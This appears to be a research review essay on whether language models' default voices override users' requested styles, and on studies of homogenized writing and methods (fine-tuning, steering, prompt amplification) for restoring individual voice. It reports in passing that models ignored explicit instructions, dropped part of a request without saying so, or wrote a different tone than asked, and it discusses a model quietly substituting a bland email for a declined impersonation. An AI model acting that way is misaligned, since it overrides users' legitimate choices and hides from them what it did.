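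OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions as well as the literal words of their instructions. A model could then return to its default voice because it judges that the user "really" wants it. The Spec addresses this danger with the example of an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret sending it and help them think again. But a model that privately decides what the person wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI had given a related reason in March 2026 for having models follow a chain of command. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone.

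These are aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect them. Deleting a paragraph about bullet points from the Spec does not change how an existing model writes, so users would notice a difference only after OpenAI had trained a model towards the revised Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI can use to track how well its models follow the Spec, including its defaults on style. Guo and Wolfe published it in March, when most of the retired guidance was still in force.

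Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action and the constitution as an account of character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. The rule-based approach suggests that a default voice is a setting someone can change. If a developer instead wants a model to have a character of its own, part of the voice may belong to that character, making it harder to say which habits a user should be able to switch off. OpenAI faces some of the same difficulty. The guidance it retired included instructions to love humanity and be curious, and Mowshowitz objects that these were never merely matters of style.

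### When a default overrides the user

A learned default overrides a user's intent only if the user wanted a particular style and gave the model enough evidence to identify it, and the model could have written that way but didn't because of the default. A draft can disappoint the user without meeting all of these conditions.

Suppose a user writes only "email my landlord about the boiler". The request doesn't specify a style, so a courteous draft doesn't override any instruction, though it may still be a poor guess at what the user wants. If most people who ask for such emails go on to shorten them, the developer has chosen a bad default and should choose a better one. If the model has access to 50 earlier emails in which the user never wrote a greeting, it has much stronger evidence of what the user wants, even though the request is the same.

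The model could also ask a clarifying question. In Jalal-Kamali's test, Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 60 of 100 everyday requests when they included no instruction about tone. Llama did so on 42, and none of the other four models did so on more than five. Asking avoids a wrong guess, but people who wanted a quick email about a boiler may find a question more annoying than a greeting they have to delete.

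A request for "my voice, but better written" is harder because its two parts can conflict. The user's comma splices and missing capitals are part of their voice, but they are also the first things an editor would correct. The user might have wanted a polished draft, since the people who edited AI drafts for Baumler and colleagues settled on texts that were still closer to the model's writing than to their own. A large style distance therefore doesn't prove that a model went against the user's wishes.

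A model's default style overrides the user's instructions if conflicts between them always end the same way. Llama's response to "concise and expert" shows how this can happen, because the model dropped one of the two requests without telling the user. One test is to make the priority explicit, as in "keep my voice even where it breaks the rules of grammar". If the draft becomes rougher, the earlier polish was a reasonable reading of an ambiguous request, but if it stays just as polished, the default is overriding the instruction. A model could also return two versions and let the user choose. This fits Mowshowitz's summary of the new Spec, under which the model should cover the likely meanings of an ambiguous request where it can.

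In the third case, the user asks for an email in the voice of their manager, and the model declines to impersonate a real person. The request is clear and the model could probably attempt it, so the refusal frustrates the user's intention. But the cause is a rule about conduct rather than a default voice, and the developer could defend that rule by pointing to the manager's interests. The user also knows that the model has refused, and can argue, rephrase the request or write the email themselves.

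That changes if the model doesn't say that it is declining. If it accepts the request and produces a bland office email, the user can't tell whether it refused to imitate the manager, failed to, or has learned that managers write like that. Researchers who measure only the distance between the draft and the manager's emails can't tell either. The models that openly declined to write a cheerful condolence message are therefore easier to assess than a model that agreed and then wrote a solemn one.

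Open refusals can still go too far. The person writing to the bereaved friend may know that the two of them have always joked about death. Under the angry-email principle, a model should raise its concern and then leave the decision to the user. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 usually wrote something other than what the user requested. OpenAI had not yet published the October revision when GPT-5 was tested. The friend's feelings also count, as well as the user's. But if a model treats a tone as a moral problem whenever it differs from what most people would send, its values will affect the user's writing much as a default voice would.

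The last case is a clear request that the model ignores, as ChatGPT did when users asked it not to use em dashes. No one but the user has an interest in the punctuation, and any language model can write a sentence without an em dash, so the only remaining explanation is a learned habit that outweighed the instruction. A single dash isn't enough to show such a habit, because a model that obeys the rule 99% of the time will still slip. The dashes have to recur much more often than occasional error would explain.

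The case alone also doesn't show that post-training caused ChatGPT's em dash habit, since post-training had the opposite effect on em dashes in Llama 3.1 8B. If ChatGPT acquired the habit in pretraining, post-training only failed to make it follow the user's instruction over the habit.

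## Whether different users' texts become more alike

Researchers can detect homogenization only by comparing texts, so they must first decide which texts to compare. Four comparisons are common, and people often cite results from one as if they also held for another.

| Texts compared | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model | An applicant asks a chatbot for the same covering letter 50 times |
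| Answers from different models | The applicant sends the same request to 25 chatbots |
| Texts by different users of a model | A hundred applicants each write a letter with the chatbot's help |
| Public writing over time | An employer compares all the letters received in 2021 with those received in 2026 |

Even if a chatbot gave one applicant 50 nearly identical letters, a hundred applicants could still end up with varied letters, because they supply different facts, ask for different things and edit the drafts. Different models could also resemble each other even if each one's answers vary widely, because they might all produce the same range of answers.

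Even if a chatbot makes its users' letters more alike, the variety across all letters can rise at first. Suppose a share p of applicants use it. For any numerical feature, such as average sentence length, the variance across all the letters is

(1 − p)V₁ + pV₂ + p(1 − p)D²

where V₁ is the variance among unaided letters, V₂ is the variance among assisted letters, and D is the difference between the two groups' averages. The last term is there because a mixture of two distinct groups is itself varied. If V₁ is 1, V₂ is 0.5 and D is 1, the total is 1.06 when 30% of applicants use the chatbot, 1.0 when half do and 0.5 when all do. Public variety can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with chatbots, such as a new word limit.

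### Answers from one model and from several

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied the first two kinds of similarity. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. To measure how similar in meaning the answers to the same request were, they averaged the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. Within a single model, the average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the sets of answers. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

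These figures are well above the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2, partly because any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8. Some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

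Nobody knows how similar people's answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they left them out. The missing comparison matters for the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the answers they collected from 15 newer models compared time to a river, but that is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it nearly as often.

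The embedding also captures very little about voice. In the same analysis, answers by one model to different requests had a similarity of 0.111, compared with 0.109 for answers by different models, so a style that ran through all of a model's answers would hardly show up. *Artificial Hivemind* is therefore evidence about ideas. The comparison by Qiu and colleagues is more relevant to style across models. It found strong similarity in function words but little in how answers open and close.

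Asking the same question 50 times also understates the variety that many users would get. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

### People's texts after a model has rewritten them

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) examines the other two kinds. It reports three studies, which use seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts.

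In a controlled part of the first study, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B each rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. The researchers then scored the complexity of every text by averaging five measures. Four concern vocabulary, such as the share of distinct words, and the fifth is the distance between grammatically linked words. The table shows how much the variance of this score changed.

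| | Abstracts, "rephrase" | Abstracts, "best grammar" | Stories, "rephrase" | Stories, "best grammar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −50% | −24% |

The published summary gives a fall of 21% to 50%, which matches the statistically significant results for the "rephrase" prompt. Gemini's 16% fall was not significant. Llama's 23% rise narrowly missed significance on the main test, though it was reliable under a second method. So rewriting usually narrows the range of complexity, but the size of the change, and occasionally its direction, depends on the model and the prompt.

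Complexity is only a small part of voice. A hundred letters could keep their full range of vocabulary and all end with the same offer to discuss further. The experiment also had one model rewrite every text using the same prompt, and no author could reject a change. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which looks for traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts, has the same design and treats its rewriting results as an upper bound. Rewriting weakened those traces more than they had weakened between the periods before and after language models came into use.

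A human copy editor might also make different writers' texts more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this with 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, each with comments from an expert. The students had revised their own drafts, and the researchers had three newer models revise the same drafts using the same comments. On a map of the essays' meanings, the students' revisions shifted the essays slightly in many directions, while the models' revisions shifted them farther in a common direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. But the students were revising their own work, so we still don't know what a professional editor would have done.

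Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting left meaning almost intact, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a similarity score can stay high despite a small but important change. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, reversed the claim to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

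When people write with a model and don't just hand over a finished text, the average effect is small. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of creative work and found that people who used AI produced more similar work, especially in tasks that restricted the range of possible ideas. Publication bias did not explain the result. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would exceed one from the other group about 59% of the time. This analysis also concerns meaning, so it doesn't measure how much people's styles converge.

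### Whether the writer can still be recognised

In their second study, Sourati and colleagues tested whether rewriting hides a writer's personal traits. They used speeches from the US Congress, student essays, reactions to news stories and Facebook posts by people whose traits were known. They trained classifiers to predict those traits from the original texts, then tested them on rewritten versions. The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over chance was lost after rewriting.

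| | Original | Rewritten | Chance | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The classifiers were not very good to begin with, so the drop of about 0.06 in most rows removes a third to a half of what they could detect, and nearly all of it for age.

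This doesn't quite show that the writers became more alike. Suppose a classifier labels people as older if they use more than five long words per hundred. If a model adds three long words per hundred to everyone's text, the classifier will label nearly everyone as older, even though the differences between writers haven't changed. The actual errors followed a similar pattern, as the classifiers more often mislabelled writers as older, male, Democratic and less empathetic after rewriting. Training new classifiers on the rewritten texts would show how much information about the writers was lost.

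The third study measured the use of particular words. In the original speeches, women used more negative emotion words than men, and rewriting reduced this difference from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations. Other links remained, such as the one between neuroticism and negative emotion words. Some of the reported losses are doubtful. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns is counted as lost because it was no longer statistically significant, but it only fell from 0.064 to 0.055.

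### Public writing since ChatGPT

In the rest of the first study, Sourati and colleagues tracked real writing from January 2018 onward, using about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles from the site Patch and 80,000 computer science abstracts. The news articles run until November 2023 and the other texts until November 2024. For each month, the researchers calculated the variance in complexity and the share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written. They also tested whether they could forecast the variance better from past variance and past AI share together than from past variance alone.

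| | Variance before ChatGPT | At its release | Afterwards | Did AI share help predict variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | Falling | No clear jump | Fell faster | Yes |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear jump | Fell | Yes |
| Local news | Rising slightly | Dropped sharply | Fell | No |

Variance fell after the release in all three places, as we would expect if chatbots were making public writing more uniform. But the abstracts were already becoming more alike years earlier, so they had some other cause, which may have grown stronger without chatbots. The only sudden drop was in local news, where the AI share did not predict variance. It also seems unlikely that a new tool changed a whole site's writing as soon as it came out. A change in who wrote for Patch, or in what they covered, could produce a similar drop.

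The forecasting test is not very strong evidence either. For Reddit, it used the previous 20 months of both series, which meant estimating about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data. ChatGPT did not exist for most of those months, so the detector's AI share presumably consisted largely of false alarms. A successful forecast also would not rule out a common cause. If a subreddit attracted many new members who wrote similarly and also liked chatbots, the AI share could predict the fall in variance without having caused it.

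The controlled experiment shows that rewriting texts with a model can reduce variance, but not how many people do this or how much of the result they keep. If a fifth of authors used a model that cut the variance among their texts by a quarter without changing the average, total variance would fall by only 5%.

### Who decides what sounds like the writer

People can edit a model's draft, but when participants in a study by Baumler and colleagues edited AI drafts of wedding vows and other personal texts, the results were still closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own. The participants nevertheless often judged the edited texts representative of their personal style.

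If that measurement is right, editing with the model makes different people's texts more alike than their unaided texts would be. Suppose two people's unaided texts are 10 units apart, and editing moves each text 60% of the way toward the same default style. The edited texts would then be 4 units apart. This is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because real edits won't follow a straight line and people's drafts also differ in content.

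The participants may still be right about their own texts. Comparing embeddings of the edited vows and something the person wrote unaided on another occasion defines voice narrowly. People write differently when they take more care, and someone may feel that a draft expresses what they could not put into words themselves. Style embeddings are also sensitive to details such as whether apostrophes are straight or curly, which few people would consider part of their voice.

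Writers may approve a text without recognising their own style in it. By the time they are asked, they have read a fluent draft about their own life and spent time working on it, and either could make it feel like theirs. They also see only their own text, so a groom can't know that three other grooms kept the same closing sentence.

Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied more on the model were less satisfied. They asked 100 participants to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 used it little or not at all to produce text. The 27 who relied on it heavily were significantly more likely to say that the essay was not in their voice. Editing a draft may make it feel like one's own, but the participants chose how much to use the model, and those who cared least about the essay may have used it most.

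A person's own judgment of whether the model gave them what they wanted should usually count for more than a measurement, provided they had a real alternative to compare it with. But no one can judge from their own text whether many people's texts have become alike, so that has to be measured. When the readers know the writer, their views matter too. In the study by Shi and colleagues, friends and relatives usually noticed when a model was doing the writing.

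A blind test could show whether participants recognize their own voice in an edited text or just like polished writing. Some weeks later, they would see their own edited text alongside drafts on the same subject that other people had edited, with personal details removed. If they rated the other texts as equally representative of themselves, their earlier approval would be weak evidence that the editing had preserved their voice.

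### The part that post-training plays

None of these results shows that post-training makes people's texts more alike. Jiang and colleagues do not establish what causes the similarity. Sourati and colleagues attribute it to both pretraining, which favours common patterns, and the preferences of a small group of raters, but they tested only post-trained models. Baumler and colleagues used a single post-trained model, and a base model might have made the texts just as similar.

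An older experiment, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), did include a base model. In it, 38 professional writers produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. Each writer worked under three conditions: without help, with the base model GPT-3, and with a version of InstructGPT. The models suggested ways to continue the text, a task that suits a base model. The writers accepted about 70% of each model's suggestions, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text in the essays written with it.

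| | No model | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of main points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Five-word phrases that repeat an earlier one | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

Only the post-trained model made the essays significantly more alike. The extra similarity came mainly from the text the model supplied, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. This is the most direct evidence that post-training helps make different users' texts more alike, and it fits the finding that post-trained models' own answers vary less in meaning.

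The differences are small, though, and the base model's figures are also slightly higher than those for unaided writing, so the base model may have had a weaker effect, too small to confirm with 300 essays. The post-trained model, text-davinci-003, came out more than two years after the base model, and the two may differ in more than post-training. Padmakumar and He measured shared points and repeated phrases, so two essays with the same rhythm and tone but different arguments would have counted as different.

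## What fine-tuning and steering can restore

A post-trained model that ignores a style request may still be able to write in that style. If a slight change to the model restores the missing voice, post-training probably suppressed the ability rather than erasing it. Retraining on recognition questions supported this inference for values, and Spectrum Tuning supported it for predicting people's responses. Researchers have tried similar changes for prose by training a model on one author's writing, altering its internal activity or amplifying the effect of its prompt.

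### Suppressed or newly taught

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can also teach a model something new. A model that writes like Margaret Atwood after training on all her books may have learned her style from them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that training on good enough examples can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own.

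A better score after training doesn't show whether an ability was hidden or absent beforehand, because both cases can start from the same poor score and reach the same good one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model had to absorb during training. They take the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, subtract the final loss on new examples, and add up the differences.

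Suppose a model trains on 100 of the user's emails, and its loss falls from 300 bits per email to 250. If it reaches 250 after two emails, it has absorbed 2 × 50, or 100 bits. If the loss falls steadily over all 100 emails, the total is about 2,500 bits. Both models end at the same loss, but the first probably only had to learn which of its existing abilities to use. A quick early drop isn't conclusive, though, because it can also come from learning the format of the task.

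A model has to learn some of an individual's habits, such as signing emails with a single initial, from that person's writing. Training on a user's emails teaches the model these habits and may also weaken its default voice, so either effect could explain a better imitation.

Fine-tuning on one author and testing on another separates these effects. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) did this for memorised wording in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Fine-tuning on one novelist's books led models to reproduce long passages by unrelated authors, which they could not have learned from those books. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Their result concerns memorised text, but the same design would work for style.

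When Anand and colleagues removed one component of the internal difference between post-trained and base models, detectors flagged less of the text from most of the models. Because removing a component can't teach a model about any writer, this is good evidence that those models could still write in a less machine-like way. The result doesn't show whether they could write like a particular person.

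### Fine-tuning on an author's complete works

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon provide the strongest evidence from human readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style by literature PhD students and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

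The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They cut each author's complete works into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt. They then trained each copy to produce the excerpts from their descriptions and the author's name, leaving out the passages reserved for testing.

Readers compared a human imitation with a model's, without knowing which was which. The 28 writers were the expert readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people were the general readers. When judging style, readers also saw the real author's passage. The table gives the reported odds ratios, and a ratio above 1 favours the model. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds and makes the preference look larger. The percentages, converted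 from the ratios, show how often readers chose the model.

| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Style, expert readers | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Style, general readers | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Quality, expert readers | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Quality, general readers | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The reversal among experts matters most. When the models were only prompted, general readers had no preference on style and hardly agreed with one another (0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts agreed much more (0.58) and clearly preferred the human imitations. They had noticed a failure of style, so their change of mind is good evidence that fine-tuning fixed it. If only general readers had changed their minds, the fine-tuned passages might just have been more pleasant to read.

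Missing information probably doesn't explain the prompted models' failure either, since they had 20 excerpts and an expert description. Their machine-like style is a better explanation. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, compared with 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to like passages less when Pangram rated them as more machine-like, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it.

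So GPT-4o's post-training had not put these authors' styles permanently out of reach. It is less clear whether fine-tuning revived the styles or taught them. GPT-4o's pretraining data may well have included many of the books, which would favour revival. Readers' preferences also didn't depend on the size of an author's collected works, whereas a model learning a style from scratch should benefit from more text. But even the smallest collection was large. The prices Chakrabarty and colleagues give imply that the cheapest fine-tuning run covered about 0.9 million billed tokens. Five hundred emails of 100 words come to roughly 65,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show that a private person's correspondence would be enough.

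The comparison has other limits:

- The prompted results combine three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results come from GPT-4o and 30 authors. For 29 of those 30, however, readers preferred the fine-tuned passage on style more often than they had preferred the prompted ones.
- Each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, which readers compared with three human imitations.
- The model's rivals were other imitators, not the authors themselves. The instructions gave those writers 20 excerpts, while the fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published.

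Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. That price covers only raw text, and turning it into a coherent book would take a lot of human work.

Teaching a model a broad tone takes much less training. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) trained small models to give short, conversational answers for a voice assistant. The models usually failed when they were only told to answer this way, but after training on 100 examples, most versions passed a readability threshold on over 90% of answers. The answers also stayed close in meaning to the expected ones. However, the readability score depends only on word and sentence length, so an answer could pass without sounding conversational.

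*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) changes even less. It teaches a model one invented word, such as "~kidmode", by training only the 4,096 numbers that represent the word, compared with 3.4 million for a more common form of light fine-tuning on the same task. Since the rest of the model stayed the same, it must already have been able to write simple explanations. But models can usually write those when asked, so this is an example of a small intervention selecting a style, not recovering a lost one.

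### Training against a style scorer

Fine-tuning on an author's text trains a model to predict the author's exact words. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a model for writing new stories that an authorship verifier scored as similar to the author's work. They did this separately for four novels, one each by Jane Austen, Mark Twain, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy.

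They built the scorer from a network for comparing texts and trained it on 100,000 pairs of passages from older books. The target score was 1 for passages from different books by the same author and 0 for passages by different authors on the same kind of subject. For intermediate scores, they used passages in which a language model had rewritten some of the sentences.

The writing model had 8 billion parameters. After instruction tuning on stories by a larger model, including imitations of the four novels, it went through a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

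1. The model writes 16 stories for the same prompt.
2. Each story receives a reward of 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness. The verifier scores style, another language model scores the quality of the story, and a simple rule checks its length and ending.
3. Training makes the stories that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

On a style scale from 0 to 1, the trained models averaged 0.98 for Austen, 0.96 for Twain, 0.82 for Hardy and 0.81 for Dickens. The best prompted model, which was much larger, scored 0.52 for Austen, 0.66 for Twain, 0.51 for Hardy and 0.37 for Dickens.

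The same scorer provided both the reward and the test, and no human readers judged the stories, so the model may have learned to score well rather than write like Austen. Liu, Bahja and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer may still respond to vocabulary and subject matter, and that training on only 50 plots can encourage repeated openings. The high scores are another reason for caution, because the Austen stories averaged almost 1, and three-quarters of real pairs by the same author score below 1. The stories may be excellent imitations of one novel, or they may exaggerate the features that the scorer recognises.

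The training also did little to limit such exaggeration, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model had a weight of 0.0005 (a β of 2,000 in the notation used earlier for preference optimization). A fair test would use a different style measure and readers who know the novels.

The result doesn't establish whether the model already had the ability. Reinforcement learning can only favour stories that the model sometimes writes, which suggests that it had some ability before that stage. But the earlier instruction tuning had included imitations of the same four books, so the ability may have come from there.

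### Separating an author's style from their subjects

A model fine-tuned on someone's emails may learn their subject matter, such as boilers, as well as their style, such as leaving out greetings. In *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) try to keep the model from learning the subject matter by using adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can train while leaving the original model unchanged.

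Another language model first rewrites the author's passages as plain statements that keep the facts but not the style. The researchers train a temporary adapter on these statements and find the directions in the model's internal activity that the adapter uses most, which should mainly represent content. With these directions as the columns of a matrix V, the method replaces the activity x with x − VVᵀx, which removes the part of x along them. The researchers then train a new adapter on the original passages with those directions removed, so it has to rely more on other features, including style. They discard the temporary adapter but keep removing the directions when the model writes.

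The method improved authorship attribution accuracy from 65% with ordinary fine-tuning to 84% on a set of 50 bloggers, and from 67% to 80% on 50 news writers. To test imitation, the researchers asked for passages with specified content in the style of 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. The first column below is a score based on how often six attribution models named the intended author. The last column measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the author's training text.

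| | Style similarity | Content preserved | Overlap with training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 11 | 100 | 17 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44 | 60 | 47 |
| Content directions removed | 55 | 68 | 27 |

Removing the content directions gave a better style score and less copying than ordinary fine-tuning, but both methods lost much of the requested content. The style score can also reflect copying as well as imitation. In a further test, when the style adapter started from one already trained on the author's passages, its style score stayed about the same, but overlap rose from 27 to 46 and content preservation fell from 68 to 39.

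Four of the six attribution models came from the researchers' own method, although all six ranked the systems consistently. The automatic judges can also miss serious faults. In a sample imitation of the American novelist Hamlin Garland, the narrator has no home to go to but is a tramp with a home later in the same sentence. All six models attributed the passage to Garland, and it received full marks for content.

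### Adding a style direction

Activation steering needs no training. As the model writes, a program changes the model's internal activity h at one or more layers to h + αs, where s is a fixed list of numbers and α sets the strength.

In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate one such direction per user. They run the model on texts the user wrote and on neutral answers another model gave to the same requests, then average the difference in its internal activity. On product reviews, preparing a direction took about 12 seconds per user, compared with 62 for fine-tuning an adapter, and storing it took 0.01 megabytes instead of 17. Word overlap with the user's real review rose only slightly, from 0.138 to 0.145, and on scientific abstracts it hardly changed. Word overlap is a poor measure of style, though, because a text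 can share many words with the original and still sound unlike its author.

*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same users, using GPT-5 to score how personal the results were. For news headlines, the unpersonalised model scored 1.12 and a prompt with five samples 1.16. A fine-tuned adapter for each user scored 1.96, the method of Zhang, Liu and colleagues 1.95, and a new steering method 2.09. Steering can evidently compete with fine-tuning on this measure, but the scores reflect personal content and preferences as well as style. The prompting result also looks unusually weak. On titles of scholarly papers, adding samples cut word overlap from 0.44 to 0.16, so the samples may have confused this model.

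A single direction may be too simple to capture a person's style. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) calculated separate directions for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure. For each, a model rewrote a sample of the author's writing with the opposite quality, and the difference in activity between the original and the rewrite gave the direction. These directions shared a large component, but once the researchers removed it, 60% of the pairs they examined were partly opposed. A plain average therefore cancels some of what distinguishes the author. Their method gives more weight to the strongest and most consistent parts, and adjusts α for each text.

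They tested it by rewriting other people's text in the style of Reddit and Twitter users. The Reddit results for Qwen3 4B, with similarity to the target author under two embeddings, were:

| | LUAR | Wegmann embedding | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt describing the author's style | 0.651 | 0.527 | 0.699 |
| One style direction | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.770 |
| Several directions combined | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.821 |

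Steering barely changed the LUAR score but clearly raised the Wegmann embedding score. Since the Wegmann embedding responds strongly to missing full stops and lower-case "i", the method may work better on surface habits than on the rest of a person's style. Simply asking the model to imitate the sample produced higher scores on both measures (0.770 and 0.737), but the outputs were 14 times as long as the source texts and copied heavily from the sample.

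Excluding ties, human judges preferred the combined method to a small model trained for this task in 62% of the Reddit comparisons. The judges did not compare it with prompting, so this result doesn't show that steering can recover a voice that prompting can't. Preparing each author's steering directions took about 30 seconds, and finding the right strength took further computation for every text. When Tran and colleagues increased a fixed strength beyond about 0.5, the rewritten text quickly lost its original meaning.

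For broad styles, steering can do worse than prompting. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, built a style direction into a Llama 3 model's weights, again without training. Across eight styles, such as happy, concise and poetic, 95% of the edited model's answers had the requested style, compared with 99% with a prompt. Average quality was 7.89 out of 10 for the unaltered model, 7.62 with the prompt and 7.13 after the edit. Editing did better on combined styles, where prompting succeeded only 75% of the time and an edit for pessimistic poetry succeeded 95% of the time. Prompts may therefore be enough for a single familiar style, while steering may be more useful when requests interfere with each other.

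### Amplifying the prompt

The method that Dong and colleagues used to lower the reading level of models' writing leaves both the weights and the internal activity alone. If z₁ and z₀ are the model's scores for the next token with the requested instruction and with a standard assistant one, the program chooses from

z₁ + α(z₁ − z₀)

When α is 0, the model writes as it ordinarily would. When α is 1, the instruction's effect counts twice, and when α is 2, it counts three times. In the earlier example of plain and polished emails, an α of 2 would raise the plain style's share from 27% to 99%.

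For Qwen 2.5 14B, setting α to 2 cut the average error in reading level from 3.4 school grades to 1.8. The effect was larger for a role that conflicts with being helpful. When told to act as a student who is weak at mathematics, the model still solved 91% of the problems, but only 11% with α set to 2. The method adds no information about children or weak students, so the model must already have represented much of what the instruction asked for, which is stronger evidence of suppression than fine-tuning can provide.

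Amplification also strengthens any unwanted effects of the instruction. The same model, told to act as a strong student, solved 92.5% of the problems without amplification and 75.5% at an α of 2. Its success at following precise formatting rules rose slightly at an α of 1 and then fell below the starting level. The method roughly doubles the computation, because the model makes two predictions for each token.

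Dong and colleagues did not test individual voices. A developer could compare the model's predictions with and without the user's five emails, but the difference would reflect the names and topics in the emails as well as their style. Amplifying that difference might produce an email that is short and blunt but keeps mentioning the boiler.

### What the user would need

| Method | What it needs | Best evidence of style | Effect on content | Whose style |
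|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on an author | Complete works | Experts chose it 74% of the time | Not measured separately | 30 published authors |
| Reward from a style scorer | One novel and a trained scorer | 0.89 from the same scorer | Story quality formed part of the reward | Four classic novelists |
| Adapter with content directions removed | A body of the author's work | 55 from attribution models | 68 out of 100 preserved | 30 authors of older books |
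| Several style directions | A sample or a few posts | Human judges chose it over a trained rival 62% of the time | Meaning similarity of 0.82 | Reddit and Twitter users |
| Amplified prompt | An instruction | Reading-level error nearly halved | Lower accuracy at high strength | Broad roles only |

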